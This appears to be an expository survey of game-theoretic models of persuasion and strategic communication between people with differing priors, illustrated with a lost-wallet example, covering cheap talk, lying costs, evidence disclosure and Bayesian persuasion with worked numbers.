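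Suppose the hearer is about to phone the café, which will say either "come and look" or "nothing here". The speaker tells her two stories about the staff. In the first, they are honest and always say "come and look" if they have the wallet, but also say it three times in ten if they don't. In the second, they are thieves who always say "nothing here" if they have the wallet, but say it only three times in ten if they don't, because they like customers to come in. Her prior probability that the café has the wallet is 0.3, so "come and look" has a probability of 0.51 under the first story and 0.49 under the second. For "nothing here" the figures are reversed. Whichever reply she gets, she adopts the story that made it more likely, raises her probability that the café has the wallet to 0.59, and goes there.

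Under any single reading, the two replies could not both raise her probability, because her probabilities after them, weighted by how likely she thinks each reply is, would have to average 0.3. Aina shows that when there are two possible facts and two possible observations, a speaker can lead a hearer to a wider range of beliefs the closer her prior is to even. If her prior is exactly 0.5, the speaker can lead her to any belief he likes, whatever she observes. He has fewer options if she has a default reading of her own.

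### Hearers who ask why they are being told

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's hearer ignores the speaker's motives, so she judges the story about the entrepreneur by the same test whoever tells it. Bauch and Foerster (2024), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, drop this assumption. Their speaker knows how the evidence really arose, while the hearer knows only a list of possible explanations and how the speaker would like her to act. She treats his story as cheap talk, a claim that he loses nothing by making and that she can't check. She therefore asks which explanations, if true, would have led him to tell it, and chooses among those, for instance by taking the one that best fits the evidence.

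Bauch and Foerster find that such a hearer is harder to manipulate but sometimes worse off than a naive one. Because she discounts precise stories, the speaker can only tell her something vague that covers many explanations, so she may miss information that would have helped them both. The friends could have this problem even though he wants her to find the wallet. She knows he would like her to try the café whatever he thinks about the thud, so she has reason to discount what he says about it.

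*Causal Persuasion* (April 2026) contrasts a naive hearer, who accepts any causal story consistent with the data, with a sophisticated one, who accepts a story only if the data rule out every alternative. The sophisticated hearer would reject every reading of the thud that favours the café, since coincidence remains possible. Her standard protects her from false stories but also leads her to reject many true ones.

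It is less clear whether real people behave like these hearers. Bauch and Foerster cite an experiment by Barron and Fries (2023) in which fit was one of the main things that made a narrative persuasive. People in the experiment used this to tailor narratives to their own advantage. These results support the adoption rule, at least roughly. False stories also may not die out as people act on them. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a model in which people believe either that masks reduce the spread of a disease or that they do nothing. The more people hold one belief, the more attractive the other becomes, so the false belief always keeps some followers.

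### When an interpretation is truthful

The rule that a speaker must be certain of what he says doesn't apply directly to interpretations, because an interpretation is a set of probabilities, not a set of worlds. The natural counterpart is a rule that he must believe the probabilities he gives, so he must think the thud was as likely in each world as his interpretation implies.

The speaker may believe that a thud has a probability of 0.6 if the wallet is in the café and 0.1 if it is in the library, and he can truthfully say so. The hearer may never have considered this, and if she accepts it, her probability that the wallet is in the café rises from 0.3 to 0.72. An honest interpretation can correct a difference in how they read the evidence, and may change what she does, but their priors still differ as much as before.

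A speaker who half believes a story can also be truthful if he includes his doubt. Suppose he considers two readings equally likely, one in which the thud was a coincidence and one in which it was certainly the wallet. Averaging them gives a thud a probability of 0.6 if the wallet fell and 0.1 if it didn't, so he can truthfully say "quite possibly the wallet." But this version fits the evidence less well than the one without the doubt, 0.25 against 0.30. If he mentions the stronger story as only a possibility, a hearer who adopts whatever fits best will believe it outright and end up more certain than the speaker.

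The speaker may also think the thud was almost surely a coincidence but find the other story useful. If he asserts that it was the wallet, he breaks the rule for facts, since he isn't certain of it. He can get round the rule by asking "Could that have been your wallet?" The question asserts nothing, but it introduces her to the story, which she then adopts under the adoption rule.

Two other recent works describe ways to influence a hearer without making a false statement. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues gave people true details that had no bearing on the question. Many revised their beliefs anyway, as if both possibilities were equally likely, and did so most often when the details appeared as clues in a story. Such a shift towards 0.5 would help a speaker who wants to raise a hearer's belief from 0.3, but it wouldn't raise that belief above 0.5. In *Memory Manipulation*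 (2026), a politician can either disclose evidence or influence which of a voter's own past observations she recalls. The voter sees which he chose, and if he chose to influence her memory, she infers that the evidence he could have disclosed was weak.

A speaker can use a false story to produce a true belief. Suppose the thud was a coincidence, but someone else tells the hearer that it was certainly the wallet. The true explanation has a fit of only 0.2, so it loses to the rival's 0.3. "Those chairs always make that noise" has a fit of 1, which beats the rival's, and it leaves her belief about the wallet at 0.3, where the truth would have left it. In the entrepreneur example, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find a false reading that leads to the correct beliefs and fits 29 times better than the true one. They conclude that people who insist on accurate explanations are at a serious disadvantage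 in such contests, and mention climate scientists who feel obliged to say that some temperature variation is just noise.

A rule that covers the speaker's reasons as well as his conclusions would forbid the remark about the chairs, which a rule covering only his conclusions would permit. The stricter rule would also forbid him to ask the leading question about the wallet without saying how little he believes what it suggests. Under that rule, the friend who thinks the thud was a coincidence can only tell the hearer that he agrees with her about the thud and still gives the café a probability of 0.8.

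## Can a speaker deceive a hearer who knows they disagree?

The friend who claims to have seen the wallet in the café can get the hearer to go there only if she believes him. She does if she updates literally on what he says. But she knows that he gives the café a probability of 0.8 and would like her to go there. If she realises that he would say the same thing even if he had seen nothing, she has no reason to believe his claim.

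### Equilibrium when talk is cheap

In a *cheap-talk equilibrium*, where messages are free and the hearer can't check them, three things are true:

- Whatever evidence the speaker has, no other message would lead to an action that he considers better.
- After each message, the hearer takes the action that is best by her beliefs.
- She gets those beliefs by conditioning her own prior on the message, knowing what evidence would make him send it.

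The definition doesn't require a shared prior. The speaker and hearer can each judge actions by their own probabilities, as long as each knows the other's. Words don't have to keep their ordinary meaning either, because the hearer infers what they mean from when the speaker uses them. There is always an equilibrium in which the hearer ignores everything the speaker says, which game theorists call *babbling*.

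If the two friends have the same evidence and both know it, they can only babble. He can't tell the two worlds apart any better than she can, so he is equally likely to say "I saw it in the café" whether the wallet is in the café or the library. When she conditions on his words, she multiplies both probabilities by the same number, which cancels when she rescales them, so her 0.3 stays at 0.3. The same argument works for any number of worlds and messages.

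If a remark she never expected to hear would send her to the café, he would make it, and she would have to expect it. His lie therefore gains him nothing in equilibrium. The 0.6 he stood to gain earlier depended on the hearer trusting him.

### A bluff that can work

The hearer has to be sure that the speaker knows nothing more than she does. Suppose instead that he may have phoned both buildings while she was out of the room, which would have told him where the wallet is. She thinks the chance that he called is q, wherever the wallet is, and he can't prove that he called. If he knows the library has it, he says so. If he knows the café has it, or if he hasn't called, he says, "The café has it."

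When she hears this, her probability for the café becomes

0.3 / [0.3 + 0.7 · (1 − q)],

which is above 1/2 if q is above 4/7, or about 0.57. At q = 0.6 it is about 0.52, so she goes to the café. She does this even though, by her own reckoning, more than two-thirds of such claims are bluffs. She is still slightly better off for listening. Her chance of finding the wallet is 0.72, against 0.70 if she ignored him, because now and then he tells her that it really is in the library.

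So the speaker can deceive the hearer on a particular day, but not about how often he bluffs. If q is below 4/7, he can't get her to go to the café, even when he has phoned and knows that it has the wallet, because a speaker who hadn't phoned would also use any words that worked.

The speaker could achieve the same effect as the bluff with a true statement. In the two cases where he claims that the café has the wallet, he could instead say, "Nobody has told me it's in the library." That is true in both cases, and a hearer who knows when he says it will draw the same conclusion as from the bluff. Whenever the speaker's evidence determines his message, he can replace each message with the statement that his evidence is of one of the kinds that lead him to send it. If he has the words for such statements, lying to a hearer who understands his strategy achieves nothing that telling the truth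 could not.

### A difference of opinion as a difference of interest

When people ask for advice, the speaker usually does have evidence of his own, and both people know it. The effect of different priors on what he can tell her is easier to see when she has more than two options. Suppose the wallet fell out somewhere along a canal path. The hearer will start searching at one spot, and her loss is the square of the distance between that spot and the wallet.

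Each friend's prior for the wallet's position is a normal distribution. Both have the same variance σ², but his mean is 600 metres from the start of the path and hers is 400. The speaker then gets a reading of the position, with a normal error of variance τ². Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, use these assumptions to study advisers who can hide evidence but not invent it. With squared losses, the best place to search is the mean of one's beliefs. As with the friends' opinions about when she lost the wallet, this is a weighted average of the prior mean and the reading. The reading gets the weight w = σ²/(σ² + τ²), where w no longer stands for a world. The reading contributes the same amount to both people's averages, so when we subtract one from the other it drops out:

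his best spot − her best spot = (1 − w) · (his prior mean − her prior mean).

If w is 0.5 and the reading is 500 metres, he wants her to search at 550 metres and she would choose 450. Their preferred search points would be 100 metres apart for any other reading too.

Another speaker might share the hearer's prior but want her to search 100 metres further along because that would bring her closer to his house. Each speaker expects a loss equal to the squared distance between the spot she searches and the spot he prefers, plus a constant she can't affect. Both speakers prefer a spot 100 metres beyond hers whatever the reading is, so they rank all her options alike and have the same reasons to exaggerate. Her prior is the same in both cases, so she interprets any given strategy the same way. The two situations therefore have exactly the same cheap-talk equilibria. A difference in priors affects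 what the speaker says in the same way as a difference of interest equal to (1 − w) times the gap between the priors.

Better evidence reduces a disagreement that comes from the speaker's prior opinion, but not one that comes from his own interests. If the speaker's reading gets a weight of 0.9, his opinion puts him only 20 metres from the hearer, and if the reading is exact, they agree completely. The man who wants her near his house still wants her 100 metres further along in both cases.

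The two speakers also have different expectations before they get the reading. The friend thinks the reading will average 600 metres, so he expects an honest report to move her, on average, from 400 to 500. The man with the house shares her expectation of 400, so he doesn't expect to move her on average. Che and Kartik call the friend's hope a persuasion motive. It makes him work harder to find evidence, and they conclude that a hearer does best to choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little.

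What the hearer learns from other people also affects which lies are tempting. Suppose she will have n readings in all, each as precise as her prior. If the speaker overstates his reading by d and she believes him, her search moves by only d/(n + 1). This makes lying more attractive to the man with the house. If he wants her to overshoot by b, he gains from any overstatement smaller than 2b(n + 1), because it now takes a larger lie to move her too far. The friend's disagreement with her shrinks at the same rate as the effect of his lies, so however many readings she has, the lies that tempt him are those smaller than twice the gap between their priors.

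Loginova (2012), in *Four Essays on Strategic Communication*, finds a sharper contrast between preferences and opinions in networks where each person holds one piece of a total that all of them want to estimate. Information from some people makes others less credible if they differ in preferences, but more credible if they differ in opinions. When they differ in opinions, each piece the hearer learns leaves less for her and the speaker to disagree about, while a lie about any one piece still noticeably changes her estimate of the total.

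### How much the speaker can say

If the hearer took every reading at face value, the friend would overstate his. She would expect this and subtract something from his report, so he would overstate it more. Exact reporting therefore can't last unless they both prefer the same spot. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in every equilibrium in effect divides the range of possible observations into intervals and reports only which interval contains his.

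The best-known example uses a path one kilometre long. The speaker knows where the wallet is, the hearer considers every spot equally likely, and he wants her to search b kilometres beyond it. When she learns that the wallet is in a certain interval, she searches at its midpoint. A speaker who finds the wallet exactly at the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or he and his neighbours on one side would switch. His preferred spot, b beyond the border, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the border is t and its neighbours are r below and s above, this means that

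t + b = ½ · [(r + t)/2 + (t + s)/2], which simplifies to s − t = (t − r) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to N·L + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Gap b (km) | Largest number of messages | Shortest interval (km) | Longest interval (km) |
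|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

With a gap of 0.1, the speaker can tell the hearer only whether the wallet is in the first 300 metres or further on. She searches at 150 metres in the first case and at 650 metres in the second. With a gap of 0.25 or more, she learns nothing from him.

Both statements can be true, so he doesn't have to lie. The disagreement makes him vague, and vaguer in the direction he leans, because she has most reason to doubt him there. This vagueness hurts both of them. Her average squared loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he said nothing and zero if she could rely on exact reports. His own average loss is higher than hers by b², or 0.01, in all three cases, so before he learns where the wallet is, he too would prefer to be bound to tell the exact truth. Once he knows,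 he would rather shade it. According to Loginova, two people who differ in opinion also both prefer, in advance, that reports be honest.

These numbers apply only to the uniform example. In the normal example, the path has no ends, and no gap is large enough to rule out informative talk altogether, because there is always a border at which the speaker is indifferent between two messages. But when the gap is large, he can tell her very little. Suppose the gap between their preferred spots equals one standard deviation of the hearer's best spot, as she expects it to vary with his evidence. With two messages, he admits that the wallet is further back only if his evidence puts her best spot about 2.3 standard deviations below its average. She expects to hear this about once in a hundred conversations. She believes it because it goes against his known opinion, which is also why she believed him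 about the library.

### Disagreement in groups

A speaker who wants to exaggerate in one direction may have no reason to do so in another. If the wallet is somewhere in a park and the two friends disagree only about how far east it is, she can trust him about how far north it is. *Rational Debate and One-Dimensional Conflict* (Spector, 2000) applies this idea to a large population making a decision with many aspects. Its members want the same things but disagree about what each decision would lead to. They debate repeatedly in public, and can speak credibly along any direction in which they have no conflict. Under specific assumptions, their disagreement eventually either disappears or shrinks to a single dimension. Once they differ only along one line, such as the political left and right, talk may no longer reduce their differences.

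In *A Simple Model of Voice* (Banerjee and Somanathan, 2001), disagreement is one-dimensional from the start. The hearer is a leader who chooses a policy between 0 and 1 for a group. High policies are better in the first of two possible worlds, and low policies are better in the second. Everyone has the same payoffs, but people give the first world different probabilities. At most one member finds evidence, and it always favours the first world. Members who have found nothing can claim to have found evidence, and the leader doesn't know which member holds which opinion.

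For example, suppose the payoffs are logarithmic, so the leader's best policy equals his probability for the first world. Members' probabilities range from 0.08 to 0.92. The evidence is twice as likely in the first world as in the second, and is so rare that hearing nothing barely affects the leader's opinion.

A leader at 0.5 who believed a report would move to 0.67. Every member above about 0.58 would prefer that policy even without evidence, and would invent a report to get it. A leader at 0.9 can trust the reports he hears. Believing one would move him to 0.95, and the group has no member above 0.926, the point beyond which someone would want that policy without evidence. But only members above about 0.86 will report to him, and their reports make his already extreme position more extreme.

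Banerjee and Somanathan prove that for other leaders, useful communication disappears as the group grows, because invented reports increasingly outnumber the one genuine report. This happens even when the leader's opinion is at the opposite extreme from the evidence. He knows that nearly everyone wants to shift his opinion, whether or not they have evidence, so he believes none of them. When the leader can check reports, people with opposing opinions do inform him, which tends to moderate his views.

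The same results mostly hold if members agree about the facts but have different preferences. Banerjee and Somanathan modeled differences of opinion because they thought many real disputes, such as those in committees that set monetary policy, are about which policy will work.

### Paying to speak, or to lie

A speaker can be easier to believe if he loses something by speaking. In the example with a leader at 0.5, suppose a member loses 0.24 by making any report, true or false. A member at 0.92 who has found no evidence expects to gain only 0.23 from inventing some, so he keeps quiet. If he has found evidence, he is surer that the leader ought to move and expects to gain 0.26 from reporting it, so he does. Only members above about 0.87 ever report, but all their reports are true. Banerjee and Somanathan prove that honest reporting may be possible only if the loss is above a certain level,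 and suggest that this is why people discuss minor issues more openly than important ones.

A cost that falls only on lies works differently. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) deals with speakers who lie at a price, between models in which lying is impossible and models in which it is free. The canal path without ends shows what such a price can do. The speaker tells the hearer where his evidence would lead her to search, and overstating this by a distance d costs him k·d². If she expects him to overstate by d and subtracts d, he gains by going further until the extra cost outweighs the extra benefit. The two balance when

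d = b/k.

With b at 100 metres and k at 1, he says 550 when the honest figure is 450. She subtracts 100 and searches at 450. She isn't deceived, and she learns everything he knows, which she could not do when lying carried no penalty. But every statement he makes is false, and he incurs a penalty for each one without gaining anything. He can't stop on his own, because if he gave the honest figure of 450, she would search at 350. Halving k, which sets how heavily lying is penalised, doubles both his exaggeration and the total penalty he incurs, and she still isn't deceived. If the path had an end, he would run out of room to exaggerate, so he would have to make the same claim for different pieces of evidence near the end.

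His statements will be literally true only if even the smallest lie carries a penalty. Suppose that every false statement carries a fixed penalty f, and that she takes him at his word. The lie that benefits him most moves her by b and gains him b², so he tells the truth if f is at least b². For the speaker with a different opinion, b is (1 − w) times the gap between the priors. Strong evidence makes b small, so a mild dislike of lying is then enough to keep him truthful.

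In a chapter that Loginova wrote with Petra Persson, caring more about the hearer can lead an adviser to lie when the two have different opinions. He thinks that she would misread the truth and hurt herself, and the more he cares about her, the worse this seems to him. If they differ in their preferences instead, a more altruistic adviser lies less, because what he wants is closer to what she wants.

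The canal path gives a simple version of their result. Suppose the speaker adds φ times the hearer's payoff to his own. Lying to a trusting hearer then gains him b²/(1 + φ) if they differ in interest and (1 + φ)b² if they differ in opinion. Let b be 0.1 kilometres and the fixed penalty for lying be 0.015. At φ = 0, he tells the truth in both cases because lying gains him only 0.01. At φ = 1, the gain falls to 0.005 if they differ in interest, so he still tells the truth, but rises to 0.02 if they differ in opinion, so he lies.

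### Meeting again

People who expect to need each other's advice again have another reason to be honest. The hearer can threaten never to listen to the speaker again if she catches him lying. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies such threats between two people who share a prior but have different interests, and who face a new, unrelated problem each time. The threat can secure full honesty as long as both expect her to carry it out. But ignoring him hurts her too, so after a lie both would rather make up than go on without talking, and a speaker who foresees this has less reason to fear being caught.

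Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that if the speaker and hearer can renegotiate in this way, the hearer can't get close to her favorite outcome, in which he is always honest and she always acts purely on her own behalf. The speaker and hearer can typically sustain a compromise, in which he may tell the truth while she searches somewhat further along than she would like, or he may exaggerate a little while she knowingly acts as if she believed him.

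The threat is harder to use against a speaker who merely has a different opinion. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's model, the speaker knows the facts exactly and the hearer learns them later, so one comparison exposes a lie. If two people disagree only because of their priors, exact evidence would end the disagreement. They can keep disagreeing only when the evidence is imperfect, and then an honest report may turn out to be wrong. The hearer would need many cases to tell exaggeration from bad luck. By then, if the cases are alike, they may also have shown whose prior was better.

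### Speaking to several people at once

A second listener can also keep a speaker honest. Habu (2023), in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, gives the example of a politician facing three voters who each care about a different issue. The voters think she is equally likely to care most about any of the three, and each will vote for her only if he thinks it sufficiently likely, with a probability above 1/2, that she shares his issue. If she talked to each voter alone, she would claim to share his issue whether or not she did, so none would believe her. In front of all three, naming one issue tells the other two voters that she doesn't share theirs. She wins one vote whichever issue she names, so she has no reason to lie. Habu traces the idea to Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, who called it mutual discipline in 1989.

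Habu's voters share a prior with the politician, but the effect also occurs between people who differ only in their priors. Suppose the hearer's brother is searching the canal path too, and his prior mean is 800 metres, as far above the speaker's 600 as hers is below it. With a reading of 500 metres and a weight of 0.5, she will search at 450 and her brother at 650, while the speaker would like both of them at 550. If he exaggerates enough to move them both 50 metres along, she will be 50 metres from where he wants her, but her brother will be 150 metres away, and the sum of the squared distances will rise from 20,000 to 25,000. Any other lie would also raise it, so when he speaks to both at once he can give the exact reading and they can believe it. If he spoke to either of them alone, they would disagree by 100 metres about where to search, and he could give only a vague answer. If the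 brother's prior mean were 700 metres, the speaker's reasons for moving her farther along and her brother back would no longer cancel, and he would have as much reason to exaggerate as he would with a single hearer whose preferred spot was 25 metres short of his own.

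## What changes if evidence can be withheld but not faked?

On the canal path, the speaker had to be vague because the hearer couldn't check his reading. Suppose instead that the reading appears on a screen he can show her. He can withhold it but can't alter it, so her difficulty is deciding what to think when he shows her nothing.

### How suspicion forces evidence out

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that the hearer's suspicion alone can be enough to make a speaker reveal everything when he can withhold evidence but not fake it. Suppose the speaker has a reading that would lead the hearer to search at 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 metres, all equally likely beforehand. She knows he has a reading, and he would always like her to search 100 metres further along than it would lead her to.

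If she treated silence as no news, she would search at the average, 300 metres. A speaker whose reading pointed her to 200 would then keep quiet, because he wants her at 300. No other speaker would gain by hiding his reading, so she should take silence to mean 200 and search there. But then a speaker whose reading pointed her to 100 would keep quiet, because he wants her at 200. Silence would now mean 100, and once she responds by searching there, nobody gains by hiding anything.

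Economists call this *unravelling*. Whatever set of readings speakers hide, the hearer responds to silence with an average over that set, so the speaker whose reading would move her furthest in the direction he wants does better to show it. The argument doesn't require a shared prior, because she averages using her own probabilities and he only has to know what they are. It requires that he can show evidence without giving anything up, that she knows which direction he wants to move her, and that she knows he has something to show. The last condition failed for the friend who kept quiet about his call to the bank, since he could rely on her not knowing he had made it.

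### When the speaker may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye introduced the case in which the hearer lacks that knowledge in 1985. The speaker may have no evidence, and he can't prove that he has none. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, work out what happens when he wants the hearer's probability for some event to be as high as possible, whatever he has found. He shows every finding that would leave her above some threshold t and hides the rest. Let π be her prior and p the chance that he has evidence. Let F be the chance that a finding falls below t, and m the average probability that such findings would give her. After silence, her probability is

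[(1 − p) · π + p · F · m] / [(1 − p) + p · F].

In equilibrium this equals t. If it were higher, a speaker with a finding just above t would rather keep quiet, and if it were lower, one with a finding just below t would rather speak up.

For example, let her prior be 1/2, and suppose that any evidence he has is equally likely to move her belief to any value between 0 and 1. If p is 0.75, the threshold is 1/3, so he hides a third of the evidence he might find. When he stays silent, he is as likely to have no evidence as to be hiding unwelcome evidence. If p is 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.09, and as p approaches 1 he hides almost nothing. Speakers with bad news can therefore pass for speakers who have no evidence, but only to the extent that speakers without evidence are common.

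### Which readings an adviser hides

In Che and Kartik's model, the speaker has to work to get a reading, and he may fail. Working harder makes success more likely, but the hearer can't observe his effort or pay him by results. If he succeeds, he can show her the reading or pretend that he failed.

In the canal path example, his prior mean was 600 metres, hers was 400, and each gave a reading half the weight in forming an opinion. If both priors have a standard deviation of 141 metres, the spot she would choose after seeing a reading has, by her own probabilities, a standard deviation of 100 metres. Whatever the reading, he would like her to search 100 metres beyond that spot.

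She searches at a if he shows her nothing and at x if he shows her his reading. He wants her at x + 100. Showing the reading leaves her 100 metres short of that, so he hides it only if a is closer to x + 100 than x is, which happens when x lies between a − 200 and a. If x is above a, showing the reading moves her in the direction he favours. If x is below a − 200, the reading is so discouraging that he has changed his own mind, and silence would leave her more than 100 metres past where he now wants her. He therefore hides moderately unwelcome readings and shows very unwelcome ones.

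The hearer works out a with the same formula as before. She averages her prior mean, in case he found nothing, with the spots that the hidden readings would have sent her to. Che and Kartik prove that exactly one value of a is consistent with what he then hides. If he finds a reading half the time, the results are as follows:

| Gap between prior means (m) | She searches after silence at (m) | He hides readings that would send her to (m) | Chance that he hides a reading, by her prior |
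|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | none | 0 |
| 50 | 395 | 345–395 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 386 | 286–386 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 374 | 174–374 | 0.39 |

When the gap is wider, he hides a wider range of readings, and she responds to silence by moving further from his opinion. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect. It penalises the speaker even when he has found nothing. The effect is stronger if she thinks he would probably have found something. With a gap of 200 metres and a success rate of nine in ten, she would respond to silence by moving back to 311 metres.

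The two friends also disagree about how much he will hide. With the 200-metre gap, she thinks he would hide 39 per cent of the readings he might get. He thinks he would hide about 10 per cent, because he expects the readings to support him.

### Why disagreement makes him work harder

This confidence gives him a reason to look for evidence. Suppose first that both of them would see any reading he found. Without one, she searches at 400 metres, which he thinks is 200 metres too low on average. With one, the difference between their preferred spots falls to 100 metres. The reading also halves the variance of where each thinks the wallet is, from 20,000 to 10,000 square metres. His expected squared loss therefore falls by

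(20,000 − 10,000) + (200² − 100²) = 40,000.

A like-minded speaker would gain only the first 10,000, which comes from reducing uncertainty. The other 30,000 is the persuasion motive.

Suppose the effort needed to find a reading with probability p reduces the speaker's payoff by 50,000p², in the same units. He then does best to set p to his gain from a reading divided by 100,000. The like-minded speaker finds a reading one time in ten, and the friend who disagrees finds one four times in ten. Each reading lowers the hearer's own expected loss by 10,000, so she gains 1,000 on average from the like-minded speaker and 4,000 from the other. If she could always see what her adviser found, she would do best to pick the one who disagreed with her most.

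When only he sees the reading, he has a further reason to find one, because if he shows her nothing, she will suspect he is hiding something. With the 200-metre gap and the success rate of one half, this adds at least 10,900 to his gain. But he will hide some of what he finds. If every adviser had the same fixed chance of success, she would do best with a like-minded one, who would hide nothing.

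A small disagreement still benefits the hearer on balance. Her loss from hidden evidence grows roughly with the cube of the gap between their priors, because a wider gap increases both the share of readings the speaker hides and the squared error each one causes. The speaker's extra effort grows with the square of the gap, so its benefit outweighs the loss when the gap is small.

This doesn't hold for the man who wants her to search near his house, because he has no persuasion motive. If she would see the result whether or not he reported it, he works no harder than a like-minded speaker. If he can hide the result, he works harder to avoid her suspicion, but he also hides some readings, which can cancel the benefit to her. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, a small difference of interest makes the hearer worse off, and only a large one helps her.

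The two kinds of difference can also offset each other. Suppose the friend who thinks the wallet is at 600 metres lives near the start of the path and wants her to search 100 metres closer to his home than he thinks best for finding it. After any reading, they then prefer the same spot, so he has no reason to hide anything. A reading is still worth 20,000 to him, twice as much as to the like-minded speaker.

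She could also let him choose where to search. He would then have no one to persuade and would act on his own opinion with or without a reading, so a reading would be worth only 10,000 to him. Che and Kartik call this complacency and conclude that she should keep the decision herself.

Che and Kartik's model assumes that the decision maker reads the evidence without bias and trusts the adviser's competence. If she tends to ignore surprising results or blame them on the adviser, an adviser with a very different opinion expects her to dismiss much of what he finds, so he works less. Che and Kartik still find some disagreement useful as long as these tendencies are weak. They offer little empirical support, but mention a simple regression in which majority opinions of the US Supreme Court are longer when more judges dissent. Judges might be working harder to persuade, but divisive cases might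 also need more explanation.

### Each expects the evidence to agree with him

The adviser's confidence that a reading will help him is an instance of a general theorem, which Kartik and colleagues call "information validates the prior". When two people have different priors, each expects evidence to bring the other's opinion closer to his own, on average, and expects better evidence to bring it closer still. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) restates the theorem for a wider range of cases.

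Take the friends at 0.8 and 0.3 for the café, and a test that names the right building 75 per cent of the time. If it names the café, the hearer's odds triple and she ends at 0.5625. If it names the library, she ends at 0.125. The speaker thinks it will name the café with probability 0.8 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.65, so he expects her probability to average

0.65 · 0.5625 + 0.35 · 0.125 ≈ 0.41.

She gives the café result a probability of only 0.4, so she expects that, on average, her own opinion will stay at 0.3 and his will fall from 0.8 to 0.71.

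| Test is right | Hearer's average probability, as he expects it | Speaker's average probability, as she expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The proof uses the fact that her odds stay a fixed multiple k of his, here 3/28. If he ends at probability s, she ends at

h = k·s / (k·s + 1 − s).

Because k is below 1, the graph of h against s curves upwards. He expects his own probability to average 0.8 whatever the test, but a better test spreads it more widely around 0.8. David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that such spreading raises the average of any function that curves upwards, so he expects her probability to average higher with a better test. If she had started above him, k would be greater than 1, the graph would curve downwards, and he would expect a better test to lower her average.

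The theorem compares two tests only when one is a garbled version of the other, meaning that someone who had the better test's result could simulate the worse one by adding noise. Both people must also agree on how likely each result is in each world, and neither can have ruled out any world. With two worlds, these conditions are enough. With more, it must also be possible to order the worlds so that the ratio of one person's prior to the other's keeps rising and higher results always favour later worlds. The theorem then applies to the expected value of any quantity that never falls from one world to the next in that order.

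So with two worlds, both people expect a test to reduce their disagreement on average, though a particular result may widen it. If one starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.1, a café result from the 75 per cent test moves them to 0.75 and 0.25, widening the gap from 0.4 to 0.5.

### Before the result and after it

A speaker who expects evidence to support him has reason to welcome a test, but he may still want to hide the result. Suppose the hearer will divide her last hour between the two buildings in proportion to her probabilities, and the speaker would prefer that she divide it according to his. A result that points to the library lowers his probability for the café to 0.57. If he showed it to her, hers would fall from 0.3 to 0.125. If she doesn't know about the test and he says nothing, she stays at 0.3, which is closer to the 0.57 he wants.

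Now suppose she knows that he had an even chance of getting the test done and that he would hide a library result. If he says nothing, her probability for the café moves to 0.23. That is closer to his own 0.57 than the 0.125 she would reach if he showed her a library result, so he still hides it. But before the test, he expects her probability to average 0.355 if he will show her whatever result he gets, and only 0.341 if he will hide library results. Hiding them makes her evidence a garbled version of what she would otherwise see, and the theorem implies that he expects garbled evidence to leave her further from his opinion. He would do better to have someone else run the test and report to them both.

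However, the speaker doesn't always want to bring her average probability closer to his own, because she might have to choose only one building. Suppose she starts at 0.55, so they both want her to try the café. After a 75 per cent test, she would go to whichever building it indicated. He expects the test to raise her probability to 0.61 on average, but it lowers her chance of success, by his prior, from 0.80 to 0.75. If she had started at 0.3 and was going to the library, the same test would have raised that chance from 0.20 to 0.75. The theorem gives a speaker a reason for openness when the hearer's action varies smoothly with her beliefs, or when he thinks she is about to make a mistake.

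Kartik and colleagues use the theorem mainly to study situations in which several speakers may each have evidence. The speakers and the hearer all start from the same prior, but a speaker who hides a finding knows something the hearer doesn't, so their beliefs differ as they would if they had started from different priors. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, each speaker hides exactly what he would hide if he were the only speaker.

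That changes if hiding evidence carries a penalty. US road safety regulators, for example, fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. A speaker who faces such a penalty hides a finding only if the hearer's belief after his silence would be better for him than the truth he knows. He expects other speakers' evidence to move her belief towards his own, so he gains less by hiding and shows more. The effect reverses if showing evidence takes money or effort. A speaker who is just willing to show his evidence then knows that the truth is better for him than what she would assume from his silence, and he expects the others' evidence to move her towards it anyway. So he shows less, and she can end up worse off by consulting one more person.

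### Choosing the investigation

A speaker who wants to commit to publishing a result may also be able to choose what to investigate. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this situation in 2011 for people with a shared prior, and called it *Bayesian persuasion*. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the analysis to people whose priors differ. In their model, the speaker has no private information. He can design any test at no cost, and the hearer knows the design and sees the result.

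Let r(w) be the hearer's prior for world w divided by the speaker's. If his probabilities after the result are qₛ(w), hers are

qₕ(w) = qₛ(w) · r(w) / Σ qₛ(v) · r(v), summed over all worlds v.

For the friends, r is 0.375 for the café and 3.5 for the library. After the 75 per cent test points to the café, he gives the café a probability of 0.923, and the formula gives her 0.346/0.615, or 0.5625, as found above. The denominator is also the ratio of the probability she gave that result to the probability he gave it, 0.4/0.65. For a given change in his beliefs, a result she thought less likely than he did therefore scales up her probabilities relative to his.

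The formula does not depend on the test. If we know the speaker's beliefs after a result, we can work out the hearer's, so differing priors do not give him new ways to influence her. They do change how likely each of them thinks a given result is, and he can take advantage of that.

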